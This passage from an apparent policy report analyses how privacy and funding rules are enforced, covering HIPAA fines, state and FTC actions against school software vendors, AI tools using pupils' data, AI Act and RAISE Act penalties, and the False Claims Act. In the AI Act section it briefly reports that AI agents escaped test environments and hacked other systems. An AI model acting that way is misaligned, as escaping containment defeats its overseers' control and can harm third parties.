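
Both sides were still arguing the appeal in 2026. The government's *Defendants Reply Brief* (2026), filed in August, contends that the judge had no jurisdiction over the termination letters, and that the agencies did not violate Title VI because they ended the grants under the grants' own terms. The American Council on Education (ACE), which represents colleges, and other associations backed Harvard. They accept that universities must obey Title VI but say that Congress set out the steps an agency must take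 before it cuts off funding.

The argument about grant terms matters beyond Harvard. If an agency can call a cutoff for discrimination a routine termination under the contract, it can skip the notice, hearing and report to Congress whenever it likes. That would also weaken Pasachoff's defense of cutoffs, which relies on those protections to answer the charge of coercion. But the 1960s procedure was very slow in the cases GAO reviewed, and an agency that takes 33 months to send a notice will deter few recipients.

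A federal judge in Washington State temporarily blocked the Education Department from ending nearly $1 billion in school mental health grants that serve 15 states, according to Law360's *Ed Dept. Can't Cancel K–12 Mental Health Grants Worth $1B*. The judge found that the states would probably prove the department had bypassed federal procedures.

*Ending the "Woke" Wars* (Hills, 2026) points out that earlier presidents also used vague powers over federal money to impose disputed civil rights duties, including Nixon with his affirmative action rules for federal contractors. HEW's 1966 guidelines were controversial too, but they specified roughly how many pupils had to move. A university told to end "illegal DEI", the administration's term for diversity programs it considers unlawful, has no comparable figure.

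In August 2026 the Education Department proposed rules that would give the administration broad discretion over education grants. California helped lead a group of states that objected. *Attorney General Bonta Rebukes Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize and Undermine Education* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the plan as the latest of many attempts to use federal money for policies that Congress never authorized. Wider discretion could make the procedural rulings matter less. An official who ends a grant for discrimination has to prove it, but one who turns down an application on general grounds does not have to accuse the applicant of anything. Money would be easier to withhold, but withholding it this way would do little to enforce a particular condition, because other recipients could not tell which rule, if any, the rejected applicant had broken.

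## HIPAA: fines for mishandling health records

A university clinic that treats both students and staff has to follow two federal privacy laws. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FERPA generally covers the student patients' records, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers the other patients' records. If a clerk emailed a student's file and a janitor's file to the wrong address, HHS could fine the university over the janitor's file, but the Education Department could not fine it over the student's, because FERPA provides no fines.

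HIPAA binds health plans, and doctors who bill insurers electronically, whether or not they take federal money, because it is not a funding condition. Law360's *What 5th Circ.'s SEC Ruling Means for HHS Programs* (2022) traces it to Congress's power over interstate commerce. The clear-notice rule and the consent requirement in *Landor* therefore do not prevent HIPAA fines. Covered organizations must keep patient information confidential, secure electronic records, let patients see their files and report breaches. Since 2013, contractors that handle patient data have also been liable for many violations.

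### How HHS sets a fine

The size of a fine depends mainly on how much the organization was at fault. The eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists the current amounts per violation.

| Degree of fault | Minimum | Maximum | Yearly cap since 2019, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not reasonably have known of the violation | $145 | $73,011 | $25,000 |
| Should have known, but no willful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | $100,000 |
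| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $250,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

Willful neglect means the organization broke the rule deliberately or with reckless indifference. The caps limit the total fines HHS can impose in one calendar year for violations of the same requirement. The regulation still lists a cap of $2,190,294 for every tier, but in 2019 HHS decided that Congress had set lower caps for three of them. The last column shows the caps it then adopted, as listed in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Data Security Alert* (2019).

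Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a clinic should have known that it had to check its systems for security risks but failed to do so for 300 days of a year, the minimum fine before the cap would be 300 × $1,461, or $438,300. The inflation-adjusted cap would limit the fine to about $146,000.

Under the eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, an organization pays no fine if its violation did not involve willful neglect and it corrects the problem within 30 days. When setting a fine, HHS must consider how many people the violation affected, what harm it did, and the organization's record and finances, including whether a fine would endanger patient care. This eases the enforcer's dilemma, because an official worried about patients can lower the fine instead of dropping it.

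### From complaint to settlement

The Office for Civil Rights at HHS enforces HIPAA. As under FERPA, a person normally has 180 days to complain. The office can also open a case itself, and in 2024 it did so for every reported breach that affected at least 500 people, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification*. The office learns of many violations without waiting for a complaint because hospitals have to report breaches to HHS. FERPA does not require schools to report theirs.

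The office turns away complaints that the law does not cover and resolves many others by giving advice. If it investigates and finds a violation, it usually asks the organization to correct the problem, and most such cases end there. For willful neglect or a more serious failure, it typically offers to settle for a corrective plan and a payment smaller than the fine it is prepared to impose. It then monitors the plan, for example for one to three years.

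If the talks fail, the office issues a notice proposing a fine. The organization has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and can then appeal within HHS and to a federal appeals court.

Unlike the Education Department, HHS can penalize a violation that is already over. In April 2020 a man asked a New Jersey care home for his mother's medical records. On April 23 he sent proof that he could act for her, but the home did not provide the records until December 1. In January 2024 HHS fined the home $100,000.

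### What HHS has collected

HHS received more than 374,321 HIPAA complaints between April 2003 and October 31, 2024. It settled or imposed a fine in 152 cases, for a total of $144,878,972, or about $950,000 per case. In more than 31,000 other cases it obtained changes in privacy practices or gave technical help after investigating. HHS had not published a later total by July 2026.

Enforcement since then has been uneven. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements between January and August 2025, followed by a six-month gap. HHS then settled four ransomware cases in April 2026 for over $1.1 million in total (Physicians Practice, 2026). In June, it announced a settlement with the health plan of Spencer Gifts, a retailer (HHS, 2026). The hospital group OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 in another ransomware case (Jaeger, 2026).

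The figures for 2024 show how much the chance of paying depends on how a case begins.

| 2024 | Complaints | Reviews the office opened itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 28,228 | 797 |
| Cases that ended in a payment | 9 | 13 |
| Total paid | $1,180,781 | $8,763,831 |
| Average per closed case | $42 | $10,996 |

About one in 60 of the office's own reviews led to a payment, compared with one in 3,100 complaints. Many of the complaints were ineligible, which explains part of the difference. But even among the 1,370 complaints the office investigated, the average payment was only about $860.

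### One breach, from attack to payment

Providence Medical Institute, a nonprofit with 200 providers in 32 offices across California, suffered three ransomware attacks in February and March 2018. The attackers encrypted servers that held the records of 85,000 people. Providence reported the breach in April.

The Office for Civil Rights found that Providence did not have the written agreement HIPAA requires with one of its contractors and had not limited access to its records to authorized people and software. In March 2024 the office proposed a fine. Providence gave up its right to a hearing, and in July 2024 HHS imposed a $240,000 fine, or less than $3 for each person affected.

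The proposal came about six years after the attacks, and six years is also the time limit for starting a penalty case. The office can work faster, but long gaps are not unusual. Lehigh Valley Health Network suffered a ransomware attack in February 2023, and the office announced the network's settlement with HHS in October 2026. By then the network had settled a class action, according to *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026).

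Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, and the payments to HHS do not compensate them. The mother in the email example would therefore gain little if her son's file had come from a hospital. She could complain to HHS, which could at least fine the hospital, but for one mistaken email it would probably only give the hospital advice.

### State attorneys general

Since 2009, state attorneys general have been able to sue over HIPAA violations on behalf of their residents. Federal law caps their recovery at $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement, but they can also bring claims under state law.

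In November 2026, New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Michigan announced a settlement with subsidiaries of the Perry Johnson Companies, which transcribe and code medical records (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*). Hackers had used an employee's credentials to steal data on more than 13 million people. New York's attorney general said that the firm did not use multi-factor authentication and that its monitoring software had recorded the intruder without alerting the security team.

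The firm agreed to pay $300,000, about two cents per person. It will owe the states another $9.7 million if it fails to make the required security changes. The larger penalty gives the firm a strong reason to make them, provided that the states check its work and are willing to collect.

### How M.D. Anderson overturned its fine

In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted laptop with data on 29,021 people from a faculty member at M.D. Anderson, a University of Texas cancer center. A trainee and a visiting researcher later lost unencrypted USB drives with data on more than 5,000 others. HHS fined the center $4,348,000, and the center lost two appeals within the department.

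The Fifth Circuit threw out the whole fine in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) for four reasons. The encryption rule required "a mechanism" for encrypting data, and the center had one, even though three people had not used it. The ban on disclosure covered acts that release information to someone outside the organization, and HHS could not prove that any outsider had received the data. HHS had not fined other organizations for similar losses, including Cedars-Sinai, where a burglar took a laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. Finally, HHS had applied a yearly cap of $1.5 million when the statute set it at $100,000. The department admitted this last mistake during the case and told the judges it could defend no more than $450,000.

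HHS could avoid three of these problems by rewriting its two rules and applying the right cap. The comparison with Cedars-Sinai is harder to deal with. If an agency fines only a few violators, almost anyone it fines can point to a similar violator it didn't fine, and the agency has to explain the difference. Rare enforcement therefore weakens the deterrent and makes each fine harder to defend. The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but an organization elsewhere can cite it when negotiating a settlement.

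### Agency fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in many federal lawsuits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings, because courts and juries had long decided fraud claims. The Court said agencies could still decide cases about "public rights", such as public benefits and immigration. It also left in place a 1977 ruling that lets an agency impose fines for breaking detailed workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in the common law, the body of law that judges developed case by case.

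The Court returned to agency fines in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T and other phone companies over their handling of customers' location data. AT&T's fine was $57 million. The justices upheld the system by eight votes to one because the fines are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the case anew, before a jury if the company wants one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes this arrangement as a possible model for Congress.

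HIPAA fines look more like the securities penalties. Once a fine is final, HHS can deduct it from money the government owes a hospital, and the hospital cannot repeat its defenses if the government sues to collect. Many HIPAA security rules are technical requirements like those in the workplace safety case, which helps HHS. HIPAA's ban on disclosure is more open to challenge, since people could already sue over some breaches of confidence under the common law. None of the appeals court decisions in the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) concerned HIPAA.

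Two appeals courts have reached opposite results on other HHS fines. The Fourth Circuit allowed the department to fine nursing homes that take Medicare money, noting that the detailed requirements apply only to homes that choose to participate. The Fifth Circuit did not let the department fine a seller of unauthorized flavored vapes through its own hearings. A 2022 Law360 article argued that penalties tied to Medicare and Medicaid are safer than HIPAA's because a participant can waive the right to a jury as a condition of joining a federal program. On that reasoning, an AI duty attached to public money could support an agency fine more easily than a general AI law could, as long as recipients clearly accept the fine when they take the money.

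A case now before the Supreme Court could complicate this. The Labor Department penalized Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, for failing to give foreign workers the housing and kitchen access promised in their job terms. The Third Circuit ruled that the claim resembled a suit for breach of contract and belonged in court. Since judges often compare funding conditions to contracts, a recipient could make the same argument against a fine for breaking a grant's terms. Fisher Phillips, in *How a Family Farm's Fight Against H-2A Penalties Could Be a Win*, expects a ruling in early 2027.

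### Few fines, and some from public money

The one-in-60 rate for the office's own reviews is a better guide to what an organization faces after a large breach than the rate across all organizations under HIPAA. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* calculates that since January 2024 HHS has announced penalties for, or settlements with, 0.001 percent of those organizations. Critics can cite that figure as evidence that enforcement is rare, but it exaggerates the problem because most of those organizations had not come to the office's attention for a violation.

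Even so, an average of about $11,000 per review is less than many hospitals would spend on better security. The average leaves out legal fees, monitoring and class actions, which may cost far more. The office started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, so a careless hospital with no breach and no complaints has little to fear from the office. HIPAA's fines are more credible than FERPA's funding cutoff because HHS imposes them every year, but they are probably too rare to be the only reason hospitals protect records.

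The other complaint is that fining a public body takes money from the people it serves. The Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma paid $90,000 in 2024 after a ransomware attack exposed the data of 14,273 people. That money could have gone toward ambulances. But the payment came to about $6 for each person affected, and the authority kept operating. It might have closed if the government had stopped its Medicare payments. A payment due only if the organization fails to improve, as in the Perry Johnson settlement, would do less damage to a public budget.

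M.D. Anderson also argued that HHS has no power to fine a state agency, because the HIPAA statute allows fines only against a "person". The Fifth Circuit did not rule on this argument. Legislators who want to allow fines against states or public schools over their use of AI should explicitly name them in the law.

### Fines in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on fines and, like HIPAA, does not depend on public money. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company can challenge its fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

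For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, at least eight times what HHS collected under HIPAA in 21 years. The Commission had not announced any such fine by early December 2026. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission may face a dispute over wording like the one HHS lost in the M.D. Anderson case.

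New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state cannot yet fine anyone under it. It covers developers of the most advanced AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court imposes the penalty, so the objection in *Jarkesy* to an agency acting as judge does not apply.

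The duty to report incidents could bring cases to New York's attorney general, much as breach reports bring them to HHS. But the fines are small for companies this large. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. If reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business, hiding it would be cheaper even if the company were certain to be fined, unless the discovery of the cover-up did more damage than the report would have.

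## School software vendors: privacy duties written into contracts

Unlike HHS, which can fine a hospital's contractors under HIPAA, the Education Department cannot fine a school's software vendors under FERPA, which binds only recipients of federal education money. FERPA reaches vendors through their contracts with schools, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An offending vendor can also lose access to a school's records for at least five years, but no vendor is known to have lost access this way. In practice, a vendor's duties depend on what its contract requires and on whether anyone enforces it.

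### The school official exception

Schools share records with software companies under FERPA's exception for "school officials". The Education Department extended that exception to contractors, consultants and volunteers in 2008 (*Family Educational Rights and Privacy*, Federal Register, 2008). The company must do work that the school would otherwise give its own employees, stay under the school's "direct control" in handling the records, and use them only for that work. It cannot pass the records on without permission. The school must explain in its annual FERPA notice who counts as a school official.

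Most school software easily meets the employee test, since a company that runs an online gradebook is doing what a clerk used to do. Direct control is harder to establish, because a principal can tell a clerk to lock the filing cabinet and check that she has done it, but cannot supervise a software company's engineers in another state. The school can instead make the company promise in its contract to follow the school's instructions.

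The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) says that FERPA's rules do not require a written agreement with a vendor, but that the department expects schools to establish "direct control" of the vendor through a signed contract in most cases. Sometimes a school can establish that control by accepting the vendor's own terms of service.

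Early contracts often gave schools very little control. Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, told a House committee that in a study of districts' agreements with cloud services, fewer than 25 percent specified why the district was disclosing student information, and fewer than 7 percent restricted the sale or marketing of that information. Many let the vendor change the terms without notice.

### The model agreement, clause by clause

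The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a nonprofit group of schools, state agencies and software companies, released a national model agreement in 2020. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, including earlier versions, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. The lawyer Mark Williams wrote the current version, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, with members of the consortium.

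| Subject | Terms in version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Control | The vendor is a school official under the district's direct control, and the district owns the data |
| Purpose | The vendor may use the data only to provide the listed services or as the district instructs, and may not sell them or use them for targeted advertising |
| Deletion | The vendor deletes the data within 60 days of a written request or of the agreement's end |
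| Breach notice | The vendor tells the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach |
| Audit | The vendor conducts a security audit every year and after any breach |
| Termination | Either side may end both the privacy agreement and the software contract if the other breaks the privacy terms |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) | None |

These terms override the vendor's terms of service, so a company cannot weaken them by updating its website. Any lawsuit is heard in the courts of the district's county, and a district does not lose a right by being slow to use it.

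Several of these duties are weaker than they look. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the vendor confirms it, so a company can avoid reporting by ignoring its security alarms. The vendor conducts or commissions its own audit, and the district sees the report only if it asks, signs a confidentiality agreement and accepts redactions. Ending the contract, like imposing the five-year ban, can hurt the school more than the company, so the district also faces the enforcer's dilemma.

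The missing indemnity clause matters most after a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor loses the records of 10,000 pupils, and the district spends $20,000 on letters to parents and $10,000 on staff time. If the district would have to spend $40,000 on a lawyer to recover that $30,000, it will not sue. An agreed payment of $20 per pupil would make the claim worth $200,000 and spare the district from proving its losses. The model agreement has no such payment either. It lets the vendor ask for its costs when the district causes a breach but gives the district no matching right.

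### Why parents usually cannot enforce the agreement

Only the district and the vendor sign the agreement. Under ordinary contract law, an outsider can sue for a breach only if the parties intended to give that person an enforceable benefit. A parent could argue that the agreement exists to protect children, but nothing in it gives families a right to enforce it, and courts are generally reluctant to infer such a right from a government contract.

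If a parent asks a vendor to see, correct or delete a child's data, the agreement requires the vendor to refer the parent to the school. Venzke told Congress that parents who ask to see data held by education technology companies often get "the runaround".

If a software error had sent the disciplinary file in the email example to the wrong family, the boy's mother would have to persuade the district to act against its supplier. The district might be reluctant, because it chose the supplier and still needs the software.

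### What the states added

Some states impose duties on vendors by law as well as by contract. New York's Education Law 2-d applies to contractors that receive student data under a written agreement. It bars them from sharing identifiable data without consent, and state regulations require encryption, limits on staff access and prompt notice of breaches. A contractor that fails to report a breach promptly faces a penalty of $5,000 or up to $10 per affected person, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. In 2024 the College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test, paid $750,000 to settle allegations that it had violated the law (Wilson Sonsini, *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance*, 2024).

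California's student privacy statute, now known as KOPIPA, took effect in 2016. It covers online services designed for schools, whether or not they have a contract with a district. These services may not sell student data, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for non-school purposes, and they must keep the data reasonably secure. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors rely on the state's unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation.

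These laws do not depend on federal money, and officials can impose penalties under them without closing a classroom. But California's statute had no public enforcement action for almost ten years, and Connecticut's, passed in 2016, had none for nine. Both states brought their first in November 2025, in the same case (Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025)).

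### Illuminate Education: what the company promised

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track grades, attendance and behavior. In January 2020 and February 2021, a security firm warned the company that inactive accounts and passwords that never expired on an internal server created a "high risk". Illuminate did not fully follow the advice until after a breach, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its settlement with the state.

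On December 27 and 28, 2021, attackers tried five stolen access keys to Illuminate's cloud storage. The fifth, which belonged to an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, worked. Over the next 11 days the attackers copied hundreds of database backups. A monitoring tool recorded 44 suspicious events, but nobody at Illuminate reviewed them. Staff noticed the attackers on January 8, when the attackers began deleting files, and shut them out within hours.

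Illuminate's contracts with New York districts contained specific promises about security. The state compared them with what the company had done.

| Promise | Finding |
|---|---|
| Encrypt student data | The stolen backups were not encrypted |
| Close the accounts of departed employees automatically | A former employee's key still worked years later |
| Keep login credentials out of software code | Three of the five keys the attackers used had appeared in the company's code |
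| Fix known security weaknesses promptly | The company had not fully acted on the 2020 and 2021 warnings |
| Return or destroy data when a contract ends | It had kept data from at least three former customers |

Illuminate neither admitted nor denied these findings. It contacted New York schools about 11 weeks after the breach, but its first count left out about 600,000 of the state's 1.7 million affected students. It did not notify those students' schools until September 2023.

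In 2016 Illuminate had also signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary code run by the Future of Privacy Forum, and had advertised this to parents. The forum removed Illuminate from the pledge in August 2022, after the company would not say that it had encrypted all its student data (THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022)).

### What Illuminate paid

The attorneys general of California, New York and Connecticut announced a $5.1 million settlement on November 6, 2025, almost four years after the breach. California received $3.25 million, New York $1.7 million and Connecticut $150,000, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025).

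New York's share came to $1 per affected student and Connecticut's to about $5, compared with the roughly $3 per person that HHS collected from Providence. California's came to about $1 or $7.50 per student, depending on which of the announcement's two figures for its students is used, 3 million or "more than 434,000". The payments went to the states, but New York's settlement also required Illuminate to offer identity theft protection or credit monitoring to students who had not already received an offer. It did not affect private claims.

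The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought its own case against Illuminate over the records of 10.1 million students nationwide. It accused the company of unfair practices and of deceiving schools and families with assurances on its website and in its contracts. The FTC was not a party to those contracts, but it could treat a broken contractual promise as a deceptive statement.

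The FTC's order, which became final on June 5, 2026, requires no payment. The *Decision and Order* gave Illuminate 90 days to delete data it did not need and to set up a full security program. An outside assessor must examine that program every two years for ten years, without relying mainly on management's word. After public comments, including some from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the FTC added a limit on collecting unnecessary data (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

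Illuminate could have to pay up to $51,744 each time it violates the order. The Perry Johnson settlement was similar, in that most of the payment depended on future failures.

The case is good evidence that contractual promises can have consequences, but weak evidence that contracts work on their own. New York's findings do not mention any district that discovered the missing encryption before the attack. Public agencies imposed the sanctions under state laws and consumer protection law, and only after a breach that the company had to disclose. The FTC alleged that "relatively low-cost" measures could have fixed each failure, so even a modest threat might have led Illuminate to fix them if it had expected someone to check.

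### PowerSchool: districts go to court

A larger breach, at PowerSchool, has tested whether districts can enforce such promises themselves. The company's software holds the main student records for thousands of North American schools. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen login to enter its customer support portal, and claimed to have data on more than 60 million students. PowerSchool paid a ransom, hoping to keep the data from spreading, but in May 2025 extortionists used the data to threaten individual districts. A Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence.

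Families and school districts sued, and in 2025 a federal judicial panel gathered the federal cases before one court in San Diego. Memphis-Shelby County Schools in Tennessee was among the districts that alleged breach of contract. Texas sued separately under its consumer protection and identity theft laws.

The value of a district's contract claim depends heavily on the contract's wording. A promise of "reasonable" security leaves the parties to argue over what a reasonable company would have done, whereas a promise to encrypt every backup is easy to test. Software contracts also often cap the vendor's liability. If a district pays $50,000 a year and the contract limits damages to one year's fees, it can recover at most $50,000 under the contract, even if the breach costs it $300,000.

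Suing together makes small claims more practical to pursue, because districts can share lawyers and evidence about the same attack. It may also make districts less afraid of angering a vendor they depend on. But each district still has to rely on its own contract, and a district that accepted weak terms may recover little.

### AI tools and pupils' data

FERPA's purpose limits and direct control requirement also apply to AI tools, as Venzke told Congress. But the model agreement has no clause on AI or on training AI models, so a district has to work out how its general clauses apply to AI.

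Suppose a district uses the agreement to buy an AI writing tutor that runs on a larger AI company's model. The purpose clause should stop the vendor from training a general model on essays that identify pupils, because such training is not part of the service the district bought. The vendor may use identifiable data for "adaptive learning or customized student learning", but reading that as permission to train a product for other customers would be a stretch.

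The agreement leaves a much bigger gap for de-identified data, from which the vendor has removed anything that could reasonably identify a pupil. The vendor may use these data to develop and improve its own products, even after the contract ends. It could strip the names from the essays and train its next tutoring product on them. An essay about a father's trial in a small town may still identify its writer, and the agreement gives the district no routine way to check how well the vendor has removed such details.

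The larger AI company would count as a subcontractor and would have to protect the data at least as strictly as the vendor, although it could accept that duty by clicking through standard terms. The deletion clause covers pupils' data but does not mention a model already trained on it.

A district could close most of these gaps with one more clause:

> The Provider shall not use Student Data or De-Identified Data to train or improve any machine learning model, except one that serves only this district, and shall hold its Subprocessors to the same rule.

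When a vendor signs the standard version, it offers the same terms to other districts in the state, which can join without negotiating. Other districts cannot join an agreement that one district has changed, according to the Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), the guide from the consortium's parent organization. A district that added the clause on its own would therefore prevent others from joining its agreement. The clause would spread more easily if a state alliance, the consortium's group for a particular state, put it in the state's supplementary terms.

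The agreement also lets a vendor add features by sending the district an addendum, which takes effect unless the district objects in writing within 30 days. A vendor could use this process to add an AI assistant to a gradebook that the district approved years earlier, so someone at the district has to read these addenda.

Many of the country's more than 13,000 districts do not have that person. The guide describes the model agreement as helping districts without "the legal or fiscal resources" to negotiate their own. Suppose a district uses 200 products, each with one audit report and one addendum a year, and each document takes two hours to review. The reviews would take 800 hours a year, or about 40 percent of a full-time job, before anyone follows up on a problem.

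Reading the reports may not be enough either. In April 2022, three months after the breach, a security firm gave Illuminate an A- overall while rating several of its weaknesses "high risk". Misuse of pupils' data for AI training would be even harder to spot, because it can happen without a break-in or a breach notice. The district may learn of it only if the vendor or one of its employees discloses it.

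## False certifications and federal contracts for AI

An employee who knows that a software company trains AI models on pupils' essays has little reason to tell the school. But if federal money helped pay for the software, the False Claims Act might entitle that employee to a share of what the government recovers. The Act also covers schools and other recipients that falsely certify that they meet a funding condition.

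### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or makes a false statement that is material to one, owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. In 2025 the Justice Department set the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes.

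Insiders can sue on the government's behalf in qui tam suits. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The insider normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department takes the case, and can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent if it declines. Akerman's *A Sliding Door to the Future of Healthcare Enforcement* notes that the Act also protects whistleblowers against retaliation.

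The government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act in 2025, over $5 billion of it from whistleblowers' suits, according to National Law Review's *Rights and Wrongs* (2026). The 2025 total is about 47 times what HHS collected under HIPAA in 21 years. It shows that the law works at scale, but most of the money came from health care fraud, so the total is weak evidence of how often the law reaches schools.

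### A $1 million grant in twelve payments

Suppose a school district takes a $1 million federal grant for AI tutoring software. It certifies that a teacher checks every grade the software gives, although its managers know nobody does. It draws the money in twelve payments, which count as twelve claims. At $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, the penalties alone come to between $171,696 and $343,428.

Most of the bill depends on how much the government lost. The government could argue that it would have paid nothing if it had known the truth. The district could reply that pupils received the tutoring, so the government lost only the value of the missing checks, say $50,000.

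| Government's loss | Three times the loss | Twelve penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grant | $3,000,000 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $3,171,696 to $3,343,428 |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $321,696 to $493,428 |
| Nothing it can prove | $0 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $171,696 to $343,428 |

If the chance of a successful suit is one in 20, even the smallest total has an expected cost of about $8,600, so the $8,000 of staff training in the earlier example would be worth paying for. If the government joined the suit and proved the loss of the whole grant, the insider would receive at least $475,000.

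However, the penalties depend on the number of claims, not the seriousness of the violation. The penalties would have been a third as large if the district had drawn the same grant in four payments.

The Supreme Court held in 2000 that insiders cannot sue a state under the Act because a state is not a "person," which is close to the argument M.D. Anderson made about HIPAA fines. In 2003 it held that counties and cities are persons, so insiders can sue them. Whether insiders can sue a school district depends on how closely state law ties it to the state.

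### Escobar: a condition must matter to payment

A false certification leads to liability only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died of a seizure after reacting to a drug prescribed at a counseling center that billed Medicaid. Horty Springer's *Universal Health Servs., Inc. v. U.S. ex rel. Escobar* (2016) describes employees who presented themselves as psychologists and psychiatrists but lacked the licenses. The teenager's parents sued under the False Claims Act.

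The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out. The center could have misled the government by billing for specific services without revealing that its staff were unqualified. The justices set a demanding test for materiality. The government cannot meet it just by labeling a rule a condition of payment or by showing that officials could have refused to pay. Courts also look at whether officials actually do refuse, as Holland & Knight (2016) explained.

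If the government pays a claim in full despite knowing of the violation, the payment is "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material. A companion passage quoted in JD Supra says it is also strong evidence if the government regularly pays that type of claim despite known violations and has signaled no change in position. The appeals court still let the parents' suit proceed again, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016).

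Non-enforcement can therefore weaken a second remedy, lawsuits by insiders. Suppose the grant agency learns that dozens of districts have no teacher checking the grades, writes to them, and keeps paying. An insider's lawyer might then lower the estimated chance of winning from 60 percent to 10 percent. The expected value of a $321,696 claim would fall from about $193,000 to about $32,000, less than the cost of litigating it.

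How much non-enforcement weakens a false-certification claim depends on what the agency knew. An agency that never investigates has no actual knowledge of violations, so its payments are weaker evidence that compliance did not matter than those of an agency that finds a violation and pays anyway. Under FERPA, the Education Department has sent letters finding violations but is not known to have cut off funding, which would give a recipient a good argument that compliance was not a real condition of payment. An insider could answer that the department had to seek voluntary compliance before withholding money, so its continued payments do not show indifference. That answer would not be available if an agency had been free to withhold money and never did.

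An agency can protect the remedy by withholding as little as $5,000 from a few districts, which would show that the condition affects payment. A public warning that the agency will start withholding money would show the same thing, provided it follows through.

### Penn State and Georgia Tech

Two settlements with universities, both over cybersecurity rules in defense contracts, show how the Act works when a contractor provides a real service but makes a false statement about compliance.

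| | Penn State | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Failed to put required security controls in place under 15 defense and NASA contracts or subcontracts between 2018 and 2023 | Failed to install, update or run anti-virus tools at a lab that did cyber-defense research |
| Who reported it | Matthew Decker, former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory | Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who worked on the university's cybersecurity |
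| Suit filed | 2022 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $1,250,000 in October 2024 | $875,000 in September 2025 |

The Penn State figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Penn State Agrees to Pay $1.25 Million*. The university had told the Defense Department that some controls were missing. According to *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims*, the government alleged that the university misrepresented when it would add them and did not pursue a plan for adding them. Decker received $250,000, a fifth of the settlement.

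The Georgia Tech whistleblowers said the university had made up the security scores it sent to the Defense Department, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025), which called the settlement far smaller than expected. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) describes the anti-virus allegations. The university's research corporation paid the settlement. Neither university admitted wrongdoing.

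The small sums fit the lower rows of the grant example. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) points out that the Penn State agreement does not mention restitution, and suggests that the government's loss may have been hard to prove because there was no breach. A false certification about AI would often raise the same difficulty, because skipping a review causes no obvious financial loss.

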